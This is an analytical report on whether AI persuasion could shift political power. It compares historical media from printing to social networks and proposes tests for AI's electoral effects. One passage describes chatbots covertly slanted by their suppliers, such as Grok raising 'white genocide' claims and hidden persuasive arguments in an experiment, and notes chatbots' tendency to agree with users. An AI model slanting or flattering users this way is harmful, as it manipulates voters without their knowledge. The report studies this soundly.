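Early analysis of the 2026 midterms has focused more on AI as a political issue than on its use to persuade voters. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in several key races, and that groups funded to support the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Gardner (2026) discusses AI as a campaign tool and as a question on the ballot.

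Democrats won control of Congress even though Republicans had reportedly been quicker to adopt AI. This result does not show that AI had no effect, because the parties differed in many other ways.

Measuring the effect of AI texting would take a randomised trial, and a simple one would have to be very large. If 1% of the people who get a text talk to the AI, and it wins over one in ten of them, the average effect on everyone who got a text is 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect in an evenly divided electorate, the trial would need about four million people in each group.

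Randomising after people reply would be much easier. A campaign could send everyone the same first text, then randomly assign those who reply to an AI that argues for the candidate or one that only explains how to vote. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 400 people in each group, and a 2-point effect about 10,000. The Wisconsin campaign had enough conversations to detect an effect of about 3 points, if everyone had answered a survey after the election. Public records of who voted would show any effect on turnout without a survey. To learn whether the texts annoyed the 99% who didn't reply, the campaign would also need a group that received no texts.

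Only the AI companies have the data to study general chatbots properly. They could follow the example of Meta's 2020 study of political adverts, in which academics controlled the analysis. With users' consent, a company could randomly vary whether its chatbot recommends a candidate or sets out the case for each, then ask them how they voted.

Candidates' attempts to influence chatbots are easier to test. A campaign could choose at random which of its policy pages to publish first, then check whether chatbots' answers improved sooner on those issues than on the others.

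## Why some shocks moved power and others did not

AI persuasion is too recent for anyone to know whether it will change who governs. Most older media changed opinions, votes or behaviour without changing who held power. The table compares sixteen cases, from the Reformation to the Russian protests of 2011.

| Case | Cost that fell | Who could use the channel | Could rivals answer? | Exposure | Measured effect | Power shift |
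|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, German lands, 1517–1555 | Per exposure | Anyone with capital | Yes | Occasional pamphlets, repeated in sermons | Cities with one standard deviation more Protestant printing were 6–9 points likelier to pass Reformation laws | Yes, to princes and lords |
| Printing under the Catholic indexes | Per exposure | Authors the Church had not banned | Mostly by printing elsewhere | Occasional | Paris index cut the chance of a city printing a banned author by two-thirds | No |
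| German radio, 1930–1932 | Per exposure | Government and most parties | Nazis hardly at all | Daily | Nazi vote 4 points lower in 1930 | No, the Nazis grew anyway |
| German radio, early 1933 | Per exposure | Nazis and their partner | No | Daily | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher | Helped rulers already in office |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Per exposure | Hutu extremists | Hardly | Daily | 10% of participation in the killing | No |
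| American radio and relief money, 1933–1935 | Per exposure | Both parties | Yes | Daily | 0.6% more relief per extra point of radio ownership | Money moved, offices did not |
| Father Coughlin, 1936 | Per exposure | Anyone who could rent airtime | Yes | Weekly | Roosevelt's vote 2.4 points lower where the signal was one standard deviation stronger | No |
| Early American television | Per exposure | Both parties | Yes | Daily | Off-year turnout 2 points lower per decade | None shown |
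| American television adverts | Per exposure | Both parties | Yes | Seconds at a time | 0.02 points per 100 extra adverts for president, 0.35 for state treasurer | Only in very close races |
| Fox News, 2000 | Per exposure | One owner | Yes, on other channels | Daily | Republican vote 0.4–0.7 points higher | Perhaps, through Florida |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Per exposure | One owner | Yes, on state channels | Daily | Unity's vote 8.9 points lower | No |
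| Berlusconi's channels, Italy | Per exposure | One owner | Yes, on state television | Daily | His party's vote 1 point higher | He took office, mostly for other reasons |
| Facebook adverts, United States, 2020 | Entry and targeting | Almost anyone | Yes | Seconds at a time | No detectable effect on turnout or opinions | No |
| Facebook adverts about audits, Mexico, 2018 | Entry and targeting | Almost anyone | Yes, but nobody did | One week | Parties of honest mayors gained 6–7 points | No, it protected incumbents |
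| Mobile internet, Europe, 2008–2017 | Entry | Anyone with a phone | Yes | Daily | Governing parties lost votes, populists gained | Partly, through seats in parliament |
| VK, Russia, 2011 | Entry | Anyone with a connection | Yes | Daily | 10% more users brought 19% more protesters | No |

Only the Reformation is a clear power shift. Mobile internet comes next, since outsiders won seats but seldom won control of governments.

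Much of the difference in measured effects comes from how many people a medium reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that having NTV available raised the share of Russians who watched it by 47 percentage points, while having Fox on cable raised its audience by 3.7 points. NTV therefore moved far more votes, despite its lower persuasion rate. Daily viewing or listening helps build such an audience, but a daily audience was not enough by itself to give anyone power. NTV, RTLM and VK all had one, and none of them put its side in office.

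### The size of the fall in cost

Places that adopted the same technology had different politics, so the size of the fall in cost did not decide whether power moved. Printers in Saxony, Spain and Italy used much the same machine, but only Saxony's rulers broke with Rome. The timing doesn't fit a cost explanation either, since book prices had been falling for decades before Luther wrote his theses.

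Large drops in the cost of persuasion don't always move power. Radio cut the cost per exposure to almost nothing and gave Father Coughlin an enormous audience, but Roosevelt, whom he opposed, still won 46 of 48 states in 1936.

Mobile internet fits best, because it cut the cost of addressing the public from the price of a transmitter to the price of a phone. But Russians who used VK had the same advantage, and their protests did not remove anyone from office.

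A cheap channel might still be necessary for a power shift, even if it is not enough. The table cannot show whether this is true because every case in it involves a cheaper channel. A test would need to include similar upheavals that happened without one.

### Control by one side

The best evidence that one-sided control affects votes comes from German radio. Adena and colleagues found that the same network of stations reduced support for the Nazis while the Weimar government controlled it and increased their support once they controlled it.

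A calculation shows why. Suppose an electorate of one million people is split evenly between two parties. One party campaigns on a new channel and reaches 400,000 people, half of whom support its opponent. With a persuasion rate of 5%, it wins over 10,000 of those 200,000 opponents. It now leads by 510,000 to 490,000, a margin of 2 percentage points.

If the other party does the same, it wins 10,000 people back and the margin returns to zero. The table shows what happens when the persuasion rate triples.

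| Who campaigns on the channel | Persuasion rate | People who change sides | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 5% | 10,000 | 2 points |
| Both parties | 5% each | 20,000 | 0 |
| One party | 15% | 30,000 | 6 points |
| Both parties | 15% each | 60,000 | 0 |
| Both parties | 15% and 5% | 40,000 | 4 points |

Tripling the persuasion rate for both parties triples the number of people who change their minds, but the election result stays the same. A party with the better method gains 6 points of margin if it is the only one using the channel, and 4 points if its opponent also uses the channel but with the old method. In this electorate, each percentage point of difference between the two persuasion rates changes the margin by 0.4 points.

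Zaller (1992), in *Two-sided information flows*, points out that political messages are rarely completely one-sided for long. Even during the Iran–Contra scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s, some Republican senators defended President Reagan, which may have limited the damage to his ratings. In Zaller's model, a dominant message and a weaker opposing one can affect different people, depending on how closely they follow politics and which side they lean towards. Two opposing campaigns could therefore leave average national opinion unchanged but still change the views of particular groups.

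The contests where both sides advertised fit the calculation well. American television adverts have small effects, and researchers detected no effect of online adverts about the 2020 presidential race on turnout or opinions. In Mexico, where rivals ran no adverts in response to the videos about the auditor's findings, the effect was several points.

The NTV result supports the explanation, even though NTV had one of the largest effects in the table while the two biggest Russian channels supported the other side. Viewers without NTV heard only the government's side on national television, so the study measured the effect of adding a competitor to one-sided coverage.

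One-sided control is much worse at explaining who gained power. The Nazis became Germany's largest party while the Weimar government kept them almost entirely off the air. Hitler got control of radio by becoming chancellor, and RTLM's founders had close ties to the Rwandan government before they started broadcasting. In these cases, one-sided control was mainly a result of holding power. It may have helped rulers keep power, as it probably did in Catholic Europe, but those rulers also had courts and police.

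### Entry by people who had been shut out

The calculation changes if the parties are unequal. Suppose 10% of the same electorate supports a newcomer, and the newcomer and its established rival each reach 400,000 people chosen at random, with the same 5% persuasion rate. The newcomer reaches 360,000 opponents and wins over 18,000, while its rival reaches 40,000 of the newcomer's supporters and wins over 2,000. The newcomer's share rises from 10% to 11.6%.

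In general, if a party starts with a share p, each side reaches a fraction r of the electorate, and the persuasion rate is f, then

change in the party's share = r × f × (1 − 2p)

Equal campaigning raises the vote share of any party below 50% and lowers that of any party above it, because the smaller side has more people to win over. This shrinks the larger side's lead but does not reverse it. In practice, an established party can usually afford to reach more people, and many of its supporters may be hard to move.

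Early Protestants fit this explanation. Their writers had no share in the Church's authority and found printers who needed something to sell. In Europe, mobile internet helped anti-establishment populists but not other opposition parties. Lesser-known American candidates advertised more widely on Facebook than on television, although nobody has shown that they won more often because of it.

Other newcomers, including Coughlin, NTV's owner and the organisers of the 2011 protests, reached large audiences but gained no power. Access to a channel was therefore not sufficient. Access to the newest channel was not necessary either, since the Nazis rose without radio.

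Outsiders seem to benefit from a new channel for as long as it stays open to them, so part of the difference is whether anyone could close it. Station owners shut out Coughlin, and NTV and VK both passed to owners friendly to the Kremlin. No one in Germany could shut out Luther, because dozens of printing shops under different rulers were reprinting his work. Where the Church and a cooperative government could enforce an index of banned books, they kept many authors out of print.

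### Audiences already inclined to agree

In 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper concluded that mass communication was more likely to reinforce people's opinions than to change them. On this view, a new medium should have its largest effects on people who already half agree with the message.

Some cases fit. Nazi propaganda was more effective in cities with a history of attacks on Jews. RTLM mostly recruited people for violence that extremists had already organised. Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's vote more in the most Catholic counties than elsewhere.

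Other cases do not fit. NTV moved people away from a party they had been willing to vote for, and Coughlin's listeners included many who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. Coppock (2016) searched 20 experiments for groups who moved away from a message, dividing people by demographics, earlier attitudes and combinations of the two. He found none. People on both sides of an issue generally moved in the direction of the information, and most of the changes lasted at least ten days. This conflicts with the evidence that Nazi broadcasts backfired in less prejudiced cities, but that evidence was weak, and reading a message in an experiment is very different from hearing one from a dictatorship every day.

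How uncertain people are seems to predict persuasion better than how sympathetic they are. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of a new yogurt. Among households that had never bought it, one extra television advert a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. The effect was a fifth as large among households that had already bought it. Elections show the same pattern. Adverts do most for little-known candidates, and NTV had a large effect against a party that was a few months old.

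Trust in the source matters too. *The New York Times*'s expected endorsement of Al Gore in the 2000 presidential campaign had a persuasion rate of 2%, compared with 6.5% for a surprising one by *The Denver Post*. American newspapers between 1868 and 1928 usually declared which party they supported. A county's first newspaper raised turnout by about one percentage point, but partisan papers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that readers may have discounted what openly partisan papers told them.

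Existing sympathy seems to matter more for action than for opinion. Broadcasts led sympathetic people to join a militia or denounce a neighbour when they might not have otherwise. Such actions can make a government or movement more dangerous, but they did not decide who governed in any of the sixteen cases.

### Groups able to act on the change

German peasants and princes both heard the reformers' message, but only the princes had the soldiers, courts and officials to gain power from it.

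The order of events supports this explanation, because popular support did not settle a territory's religion until its ruler acted. Cantoni (2010), in *Adopting a New Religion*, notes that townspeople and many peasants soon took up the new faith, but rulers began to adopt it formally only about ten years after Luther's first protests. Rulers had reason to be cautious because it was unclear whether the Emperor would allow it. As late as 1543, he made the large Duchy of Jülich-Kleve-Berg give up its plans to become Protestant.

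The failures of Coughlin and the Russian protesters also fit this pattern. Coughlin could turn voters against Roosevelt, but his own party won less than 2% of the vote, and he had no allies in office. The protesters had no support from any part of the state. In Germany, by contrast, Hindenburg and Papen gave Hitler the chancellorship, and he then used the police and emergency decrees against his opponents.

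Mobile internet is a counterexample, because European populists won seats without help from an army or a ruling class. But they won them in fair elections, a way to turn opinion into power that German peasants did not have. Rwanda shows that armed supporters are not enough if an opponent has a better army.

Explaining power shifts by who was able to act risks circular reasoning, because somebody gains from every shift and we can always say afterward that the winners were able to act. A fairer test is whether we could have used what rulers were able to do beforehand to predict which of them would convert.

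In Cantoni's data on 103 territories and self-governing cities of the Holy Roman Empire, stronger territories were less likely to become Protestant. A territory whose assessed contribution to the Empire's war tax was one standard deviation higher was 23.6 percentage points less likely to be Protestant by 1600. If only the ability to defy the Emperor mattered, the strongest rulers should have been the most likely to convert. Territories ruled by bishops were also less likely to convert, although a bishop might have turned his lands into a family inheritance by doing so. Territories where the Church had been stronger beforehand were no more or less likely to convert. Cantoni warns that these correlations may not be causal.

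Rulers therefore also needed a motive and some protection. Curuk and Smulders (2016) found that poorer places with more economic potential were more likely to adopt the Reformation, and argue that existing institutions suited these places least. A strong Protestant neighbour may have made conversion safer, although Cantoni's evidence for this relies partly on distance from Wittenberg, a doubtful measure. Strong Catholic rulers may have had less need to convert, since Cantoni and colleagues found that wealth also moved from the Church to secular lords in Catholic territories.

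In the sixteen cases, a change in opinion shifted power only when a fair election or an organised group with its own resources carried it through. This condition is less useful for prediction, because many groups with enough resources had no reason to act or were too afraid to.

### How far to trust the comparison

Sixteen cases are very few for testing five explanations, and they are not independent, since six come from the United States and three from Germany. In the Reformation, the only clear power shift, outsiders gained entry, the audience was ready to listen, and lords were able to act. We can't tell from one case how much each of these mattered, or whether the shift needed all three.

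The studies also measured outcomes over very different periods. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's list, the time between message and outcome is a few days for most turnout experiments, three months for NTV, up to four years for Fox and ten years for the arrival of television. The studies of the Reformation follow cities until 1600. A researcher who assessed printing in 1500 would have found that it mostly served the Church, and one who looked for Coughlin's effect on voting in 1972 would have found none.

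People remember the printing press and Nazi radio because important events followed them. A list of famous cases will therefore exaggerate how often a new medium changes history. Cases where little happened, such as the partisan American newspapers, help correct this, but researchers have less reason to look for them.

Journals are also more likely to publish striking results, so the largest published figures, such as a persuasion rate of 28% for Coughlin, are probably too high, although his broadcasts could still have been unusually persuasive. Some studies avoid this problem by including every experiment in a collection, whatever its result. Hewitt and colleagues did this with American campaigns' own tests of their adverts, and found small but meaningful differences between adverts.

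Comparisons between places have the opposite weakness, because they miss anything a medium changed everywhere at once. The political scientist Gary King told the Harvard Gazette that almost anyone in a country might see what a news outlet publishes, so researchers have to study the effect on the whole country. His team ran a series of national experiments, each counting as one observation. Nobody can run such a series on the arrival of radio, which happened once in each country.

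Errors in measuring who saw what can also hide effects. Bartels (1993) wrote in *Messages received* that the persuasive effects of the mass media might be "more fugitive than minimal", meaning they may be real but hard to detect. Publication bias makes effects look too large, while local comparisons and poor measurement usually make them look too small. We don't know which error is bigger overall.

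The safest conclusions come from comparing the same technology under different conditions, because they do not depend on the exact size of any effect. Presses worked alike in Saxony and Spain, and German stations stayed on the air when their political control changed. These comparisons support three claims:

- The size of the fall in cost is a poor guide to who will gain power.
- A medium moves more votes when rivals cannot answer on it.
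- Outsiders gain less where a government or a few owners can close the channel.

The claim that a shock moves power only if there is a fair election or a group able to act is more tentative. It fits all sixteen cases, but the best evidence for it comes from one period of German history. Existing sympathy seems to better explain who acts on propaganda than who takes office.

We cannot use the table to estimate how likely a new medium is to shift power. One clear case in sixteen does not imply a 6% chance, because the cases are not a random sample and some of the media are still having effects.

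## What to expect from AI persuasion, and how to test it

The historical cases are useful for deciding where to look for AI's effects, but not for estimating how likely AI is to shift power. People who write about AI persuasion have made three main forecasts, and each fits some of the cases.

### Three forecasts

One forecast is that AI will concentrate power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways this could happen. Companies, campaigns and governments that already spend heavily on influence could get the most capable systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Or, if every side had the same systems, power could go to the companies that build them, because these companies decide which positions their models will argue for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that any organisation with a cheaper or more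 widely used model could influence its users without their noticing, and that rich people could fund models as political investments, as they do newspapers.

Another is that AI will help poorer challengers. The researchers who tested AI against champion debaters also think cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. They present both outcomes as possible without choosing between them.

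The last view is that AI will change little. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that political views are hard to change, that messages compete for attention that is "in short supply", and that people in the experiments were paid to talk to AI. He worries more that governments and news organisations will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly.

The forecasts differ on what is scarce. If good advocates are scarce, AI helps whoever could not afford them. If the best models are scarce, their owners gain. If attention is scarce, AI does little for anyone who doesn't already have an audience.

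The evidence that attention is scarce is the strongest so far. The idea that rich campaigns will win by buying better models is weaker, because training made a small, free model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The concern about suppliers is harder to dismiss, since companies with popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns lack.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

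The three forecasts mostly assume persuaders want to win over as many people as possible. In the model Kunievsky published in December 2025, a ruling elite may prefer an evenly split public.

Each year, the elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change between years. It gets the policy it wants if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to move public opinion, and the cost rises faster than the distance, so moving opinion 10 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 5.

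Suppose the elite gains 1 in each year that it gets its way, and that changing the minds of a fraction x of the public costs 25x². Changing the minds of 10% of the public then costs 0.25, and changing the minds of 20% costs 1. This year 60% of people support the policy the elite wants, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next year.

If the elite leaves opinion alone, it has a 50% chance of paying 0.25 next year, an expected cost of 0.125. If it spends 0.028 now to lower support to 56.7%, next year's expected cost falls to 0.056, for a total of 0.083. The elite therefore does best to make its own policy slightly less popular.

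Cheaper persuasion makes this worthwhile in more situations. If 80% of people support the policy, reversing that majority next year would cost 2.25, more than the elite would gain, so the elite leaves opinion alone. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would do best to lower support to 70% now. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion at least as far towards an even split when persuasion is cheaper.

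A rival can reverse this. Suppose two elites with opposite goals take turns in office, and 65% of people support the current elite's policy. Next year, the rival could and would overturn that majority at a cost of 0.56. If the current elite raises support to 70%, overturning it would cost the rival 1, which is no longer worthwhile. Raising support costs the current elite only 0.06 and gives it an even chance of getting its way next year. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions, and they can make the public more united.

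Safe majorities disappear if persuasion becomes cheap enough. In this example, if costs fell to a quarter of their original level, the current elite would need 90% support to be safe. If costs fell below 16% of that level, even unanimous support would not be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of longer contests, very cheap persuasion again pulls opinion towards an even split, because neither side can stop the other from overturning its majority.

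The model makes several strong assumptions. The two elites take turns on a fixed schedule, so persuasion never decides who governs. Only the elite in office can persuade people, both elites face the same persuasion costs, and there is only one yes-or-no issue. Opinion also stays where an elite leaves it until an elite moves it again.

The last assumption fits AI poorly, since most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. If opinion drifts back within a year, an elite gains little by moving it in advance, and a majority built by persuasion will not deter a rival for long. Real parties also campaign at the same time. The model therefore seems most relevant to a government that can keep up its messages for years unopposed. Under such a government, it predicts that opinion will move towards an even split on policies the government might reverse, and less so on policies it is sure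 to keep.

### How AI differs from older media

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a pamphlet or broadcast cannot do.

Unlike a broadcast audience, chatbot users also choose the subject. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. A voter like him is interested and probably undecided, so he may be easier to influence than someone who happens to see an advert.

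Such conversations are a tiny share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

A chatbot can also act as an adviser. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who wanted to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced.

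The closest older parallel to a chatbot's advice is a newspaper endorsement, which persuaded far more readers when it was surprising than when it was expected. If people see a chatbot as neutral, its advice might work like a surprising endorsement. But chatbots tend to agree with their users. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports a person's existing leanings, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

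Finally, a few AI companies serve people on every side of politics. Fox News lost little by annoying Democrats, who could watch something else. A chatbot company that favoured one party would risk annoying about half its users, but it would also reach people who would never choose a partisan channel. Campaigns also buy AI from these companies, so a company could refuse to help one side, much as American radio stations refused to sell airtime to Father Coughlin.

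### Natural experiments with AI

Older media reached some towns years before others, but a new AI model can become available in most of the world on the same day. To measure its effects, researchers will have to find other differences in who uses it.

| Event | Whom to compare | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A company launches an assistant in some countries first | People in the early and late countries | The company may avoid countries with stricter laws or tenser politics |
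| A service fails shortly before a vote | Its regular users and a rival's regular users | Most outages are short, and people can switch |
| A government bans an assistant | People in the country and in its neighbours, before and after | Governments may impose bans during political crises, and some people get round them |
| A phone, browser or app changes its default model | People whose default changed and people whose default did not | Other features may change at the same time |

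Changes to defaults are probably the most useful for testing AI persuasion because they happen often and users do not choose them. They are like differences in Fox News's channel number, which affected how much people watched for reasons unrelated to their politics. Bans are rarer, but Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy, not because of an election.

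Elections can also serve as natural experiments. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Of 210 topics, only two grew more in the states with May primaries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches about the primaries had already risen in April. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

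*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared conversations just before and after the winner of the 2024 presidential election was announced. People talked more about politics afterwards, but the levels of emotion and partisanship changed mainly among Americans.

These studies measure what people talk about, but not whether the conversations change their votes. To measure that, researchers would need users' consent to link their conversations to surveys. Anthropic has set a useful precedent by letting three outside groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 while protecting users' privacy.

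### Eight expectations

The thresholds and dates below are judgements made for this report. A study should count as refuting an expectation only if its whole 95% confidence interval falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Otherwise, a small study could easily refute a correct expectation by chance.

### 1. AI will barely change well-contested general elections

Adverts moved few votes in American presidential races, where both sides advertised and most voters already knew whom they preferred. AI will probably have little more effect in these races, even if one campaign uses it much more than its rival.

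A campaign could test this by randomly choosing which areas its AI contacts, and researchers could then compare votes in those areas with votes elsewhere. A gain of more than one percentage point of vote share among all voters in a national general election by the end of 2029 would refute the expectation. That is twice the gain that Sides and colleagues estimated from moving from an extreme disadvantage to an extreme advantage in presidential television advertising.

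The trial would need about 1,200 ZIP codes to reliably detect an effect one point above the threshold, judging by the precision of the 2018 Facebook trial in Florida, which covered 210. The only evidence so far is indirect. The AI texts in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election probably shifted vote share by less than 0.1 points, and that was a state race.

### 2. Effects will be larger in primaries, referendums and local races

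An extra television advert helped a candidate for state treasurer about 17 times as much as it helped a presidential candidate. Campaign contact also changed votes in primaries and ballot measures more often than in general elections.

A company that sells AI texting could run a randomised trial among the people who reply, in many kinds of election. The expectation is wrong if, by the end of 2028, the effect per conversation in primaries, referendums and local elections is less than 1.5 times the effect in general elections for president, governor and Congress.

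The survey experiments mostly support this, since chatbots moved opinion more on a Massachusetts ballot measure than in the American presidential race. But the effects were also large in national elections in Canada and Poland, so how firmly voters have made up their minds may matter more than the type of election. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for smaller races that get little news coverage, so AI may also reach more people in those races.

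### 3. Newcomers will gain votes, but seldom office

Cheaper entry helped early Protestant writers and, more recently, European populists.

A group that recruits first-time candidates could offer AI campaign tools and training to a randomly chosen half of them, then compare the two halves' vote shares. If the half offered AI does less than one point better by the end of 2028, AI has not helped newcomers much. After adjusting for how each district usually votes, candidates' results might typically differ by about 8 points, in which case the trial would need about 1,000 candidates to show that the gain was below one point.

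The lottery should also include some well-funded candidates. If they gained more from the same tools than poorly funded candidates did, that would support the forecast that AI concentrates power. Evidence so far covers only whether chatbots can find information about little-known candidates, not whether those candidates get more votes.

### 4. Effects will be large where one government controls the assistants

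German radio hurt the Nazis when their opponents controlled it and helped them after they took control of it. In Russia, the one large television channel that criticised the government's party lowered that party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. A state-controlled assistant could similarly help the government if people had no other assistant and little independent news.

In a country that blocks foreign assistants, researchers could give randomly chosen people free access to an uncensored one for at least three months, then compare their support for the government with that of a control group. A difference of less than 3 points, about a third of the Russian television effect, would count against this expectation. The trial would need about 2,200 people in each group and should be feasible by the end of 2030. It could put participants at risk, and they might not answer honestly, so a sudden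 ban in a freer country might be a better test.

There is no direct evidence yet. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found that a slanted chatbot had little effect, but its participants lived in the United States and could freely hear other views. The chatbot was also told to raise the issue at most once in a relevant session, and a government's chatbot might raise it more often.

### 5. Suppliers will be able to move opinion slightly by changing a model

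A company can change what its chatbot tells millions of people by editing its instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Because the problem was obvious, the episode is a better example of how easy it is to change a chatbot than of how to persuade people with one.

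Velez and colleagues tested subtler, hidden arguments about a universal basic income. These moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, an effect barely distinguishable from zero.

If one company served a quarter of American adults (about half of those who use chatbots) and moved them all by one point, the average shift among adults would be 0.25 points. That could decide a very close election, but Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

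Even this restrained slant led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations.

Outside groups could ask each major chatbot the same political questions every day. When a chatbot's answers shifted towards one side, the groups could compare its users' opinions with those of people who had not yet received the new version. Companies already run similar tests on their own models. Anthropic, for example, used more than 600 prompts to check whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms.

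The expectation would be wrong if the average effect across at least five such changes were below 0.02 or above 0.2 standard deviations. An effect above 0.2 would mean that a hidden slant works more than half as well as an openly persuasive conversation. Ruling out an effect of 0.02 would take about 8,300 users, and the work could be complete by the end of 2028. A slant might be more persuasive if a company built it in through training instead of instructions, but nobody has tested that kind over weeks of ordinary use.

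### 6. Effects will grow with habitual use

Daily programmes seem to renew their influence before it fades. By analogy, a slanted assistant should have more influence on people who have used it every day for a year.

So far the evidence suggests that the effect of AI persuasion does not accumulate. Velez and colleagues surveyed people in seven of the eight weeks and found no clear increase in the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. The effect was larger among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one in the seven days before it (0.059). The effect may therefore fade, though these groups may have differed in other ways.

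But two persuasive conversations in eight weeks hardly amount to a habit, whereas the Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched about two hours a day. A fairer test would last a year and give people at least one persuasive conversation a week on subjects they had raised themselves. If such a trial found an effect below 0.07 standard deviations (twice the eight-week figure) by the end of 2028, habit would not be adding much.

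### 7. Rulers will restrict access to assistants they do not control

Governments that censored or took over newspapers, television and social networks will probably do the same to AI. The Church banned books, and Russia's television channel NTV and social network VK passed to owners friendly to the Kremlin. China already requires public chatbots to pass a government review.

Most simply, researchers could list the countries that blocked a major social network for political reasons between 2020 and 2025, then run automated tests from inside each one to check whether the main foreign AI assistants work. If fewer than a third of these governments have blocked the assistants or required a licence by the end of 2030, the expectation is wrong. By then ChatGPT will be eight years old, the age VK was when its founder lost control of it.

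Comparing the dates of new restrictions with those of elections and protests would help show why governments impose them. A government that blocks an AI assistant weeks before a vote is probably worried about politics, whereas one that acts after a data leak may not be.

### 8. AI will change opponents' minds, not only mobilise supporters

Nazi broadcasts had the largest effect in cities with a history of antisemitism. In most experiments, though, AI has changed opponents' views more than supporters'.

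In the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who were relatively hostile at the start (the 25th percentile of initial opinion) and 3.7 points among those who were relatively favourable (the 75th). This is partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

These experiments paid opponents to stay and talk. In a real campaign, the people who reply to a text may mostly be supporters, and opponents may stop reading. In the petition experiments, too, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

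A texting trial could test this if the campaign's first message asked people whom they supported. The expectation would be wrong if fewer than one in five of the votes the campaign gained came from people who had backed the other side. In that case, AI would probably matter more for turnout, donations and protest than for changing minds, as radio did in Rwanda. Two or three large campaigns could run this test by the end of 2028.
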